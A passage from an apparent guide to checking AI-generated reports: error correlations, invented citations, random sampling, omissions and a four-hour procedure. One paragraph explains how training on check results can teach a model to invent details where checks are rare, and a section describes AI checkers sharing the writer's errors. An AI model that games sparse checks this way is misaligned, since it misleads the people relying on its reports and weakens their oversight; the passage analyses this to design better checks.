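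This means that a wrong birth date doesn't usually make the other facts in a biography more likely to be wrong. The correlations can't show whether some biographies are more reliable than others, because they compare each fact with the average for its own biography. A mistake about what the subject is can lead to more errors than a wrong date, as when the models gave many false facts about places that don't exist.

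One of the few tests that include errors of logic comes from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an AI checker to find contradictions in thousands of long stories by different models. Errors of factual detail correlated at 0.30 with errors of characterization, such as a character forgetting a skill, and at 0.26 with broken rules of the story's world. They correlated at only 0.18 with errors of timeline and plot logic, which include effects without causes. The figures pool good and bad models, so even these weak correlations may partly reflect weaker models making more errors of every kind.

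Invented references may be a more serious sign. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and used the rise in untraceable titles since ChatGPT's release to estimate how many were invented. The rate was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts rejected by moderators of the preprint server arXiv as in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check references, so many of the rejected papers probably had other faults too. But the invented references were spread thinly across many papers that otherwise looked sound, and an estimated 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past the moderators. One invented reference is therefore good evidence that nobody looked up that source, but weak evidence that the whole paper is worthless.

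What an error shows about how the text was produced matters more than the error's size. The checker can correct a transposed year and move on. If a report confuses casualties with deaths, the checker should recheck every casualty figure and any conclusion that uses one. If a cited source doesn't exist, the checker should open the other sources behind the same argument.

### Why some checks should be random

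The priorities depend on error rates that the checker has mostly guessed, and targeted checks can't correct the guesses for the parts they skip. A checker who never looks at peripheral details can't tell whether 3% or 20% of them are wrong.

In an essay on news accuracy, the journalist Jonathan Stray proposed that newsrooms continuously check a random sample of their stories. He estimated that a newsroom that publishes 1,000 stories a month and checks 60 could know its monthly error rate to within about 10 percentage points, and its three-month average to within 6. Stray gives these as 95% margins, but they match 90% margins. For an error rate near 50%, the standard formula gives 95% margins of about 12 and 7 points.

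Random samples also measure how well the other checks work. Stray estimates that about 3% of news errors get corrected. If a sample suggests that a newspaper publishes 500 errors a month and its correction log lists 15, the log contains about 3% of them. A company that uses AI to write reports could compare its ordinary checks with a random sample in the same way.

A single report is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If ten randomly chosen details are all correct, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Checking five details from each of 40 reports would be far more useful, because a measured rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

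Random checks can also uncover errors that the checker had no reason to suspect. In the worked example, they take no time away from checking inferences, because the last 10 minutes are too short to check another one. The checker only has to choose the five peripheral details at random instead of taking the first five. Checking 15 more random details instead of one inference would reduce the loss removed by about 2.6 units, or 5%.

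A third reason applies when the results of checks help to train a model. If the model gains reward for a full and confident answer and loses it only when a checker finds an error, training can make it careful only in the places people check, even without any intention to deceive. Random checks leave no part of an answer predictably unchecked, but if they are rare, the penalty for an error must be large. If a checker looks at 5% of the details and catches 95% of the errors among them, inventing a detail raises the model's expected reward unless the penalty is more than 21 times the gain. Someone who checks a single report for their own use does not affect the model in this way.

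### Looking for what isn't there

None of the 128 items in the worked example is an omission, so even eight hours of perfect checking would miss every omission. Searching for omissions needs its own share of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report leaves out something decisive, with a loss of 100, and that half an hour of searching would find it 40% of the time. The search then has a priority of 0.13, slightly higher than checking an inference. These numbers are guesses, but there is little reason to assume a much lower chance of an omission. Clinicians agreed on about three omissions per hospital summary, and news sources complained most often about missing information.

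One way to find omissions is to list, before reading the report, what a good answer should contain. For a report on a medicine, the list might include the main alternatives, the patients who must not take it and the best study that found no benefit. Reading the report first may make it harder to think of what is missing, because the topics it covers influence which topics seem important.

A checker can also look for omissions by reading the most important source first and asking which of its findings should have appeared in the report. This can reveal a warning or an exception that the model left out, which a checker can miss by only asking whether the source supports each sentence. A second model can help by answering the original question without seeing the report. Its answer may include something missing from the report, though both may omit the same thing.

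### Errors that a model and its checker share

An AI checker can go through 128 items in minutes, which raises its priority on every line. But a checker that has learned the same false fact as the writer will approve it, which lowers the checker's detection probability.

Models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models made more similar errors. Part of the similarity may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that doesn't make a second model's approval more reassuring.

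Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two types of AI judge, LLMs and "decision models", that grade work against a set of criteria. Both types made errors in the same places, and so did more expensive versions. The LLMs repeated nearly all of the errors that one decision model made confidently. The models' shared training could explain this, but so could unclear criteria or disagreement among the human graders.

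A second AI checker can add much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checkers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, together they catch 68%. A third or fourth AI checker, however cheap, might then add almost nothing.

An AI checker is more useful for checks that don't rely on its memory. It can rerun a calculation, compare a sentence with the source passage, or look for contradictions within the report. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in stories, and their AI checker found 55% of them, while two professional novelists found 17%. In the AI-written stories they studied, contradictions over dates, places and quantities were on average a quarter to a third of the story apart, so a reader would have to remember a detail over that distance to notice the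 conflict.

Giving the checker a source doesn't help if the source is wrong, as with the article on Gemini 4 Carbon. When a conclusion depends on a detail, a person should ask the AI to find the original record, and then read the relevant passage.

### A procedure for one report

The schedule below takes the same four hours as the worked example but includes time for sorting the details and searching for omissions. It covers five inferences instead of seven, so it removes 43.6 units of the original loss instead of 49.6. Based on the figures above, searching for omissions and confirming the subject would remove nearly 7 units not counted in the example.

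1. **Prepare (10 minutes).** Write down the decision that depends on the report. Before reading it, list what a good answer should cover.
2. **Sort (20 minutes).** Read the report once and put its conclusion in a single sentence. Mark the inferences that the conclusion needs and every name, date, number or reference that would change it if wrong. Meanwhile, have an AI checker look for contradictions and redo the arithmetic.
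3. **Confirm the subject (5 minutes).** Make sure that the report is about the right person, product or law, in the right version, and that it uses its main terms correctly.
4. **Trace the decisive details (20 minutes).** Follow each one back to whoever first measured or recorded it. For a reference, find the passage that supports the claim.
5. **Look for omissions (20 minutes).** Read the main findings and warnings of the most important source, search for the best evidence against the conclusion, and compare both with the list from step 1.
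6. **Examine five inferences (150 minutes).** Start with those that would do the most harm if wrong. For each, ask whether the source claims as much as the report does, what else could explain the evidence, and whether the conclusion would survive without this step.
7. **Check five peripheral details at random (10 minutes).** Use a random number generator, because people tend to pick details that look odd.
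8. **Revise the plan (5 minutes, or sooner if an error turns up).** Correct an isolated slip. If an error came from a misunderstanding or an invented source, check whatever else depends on it, even if this means dropping an inference. Two wrong details among the random five would happen less than 1% of the time at an error rate of 3%, so in that case assume a higher rate and work out the priorities again. Tell anyone who will use the report which inferences nobody has checked.
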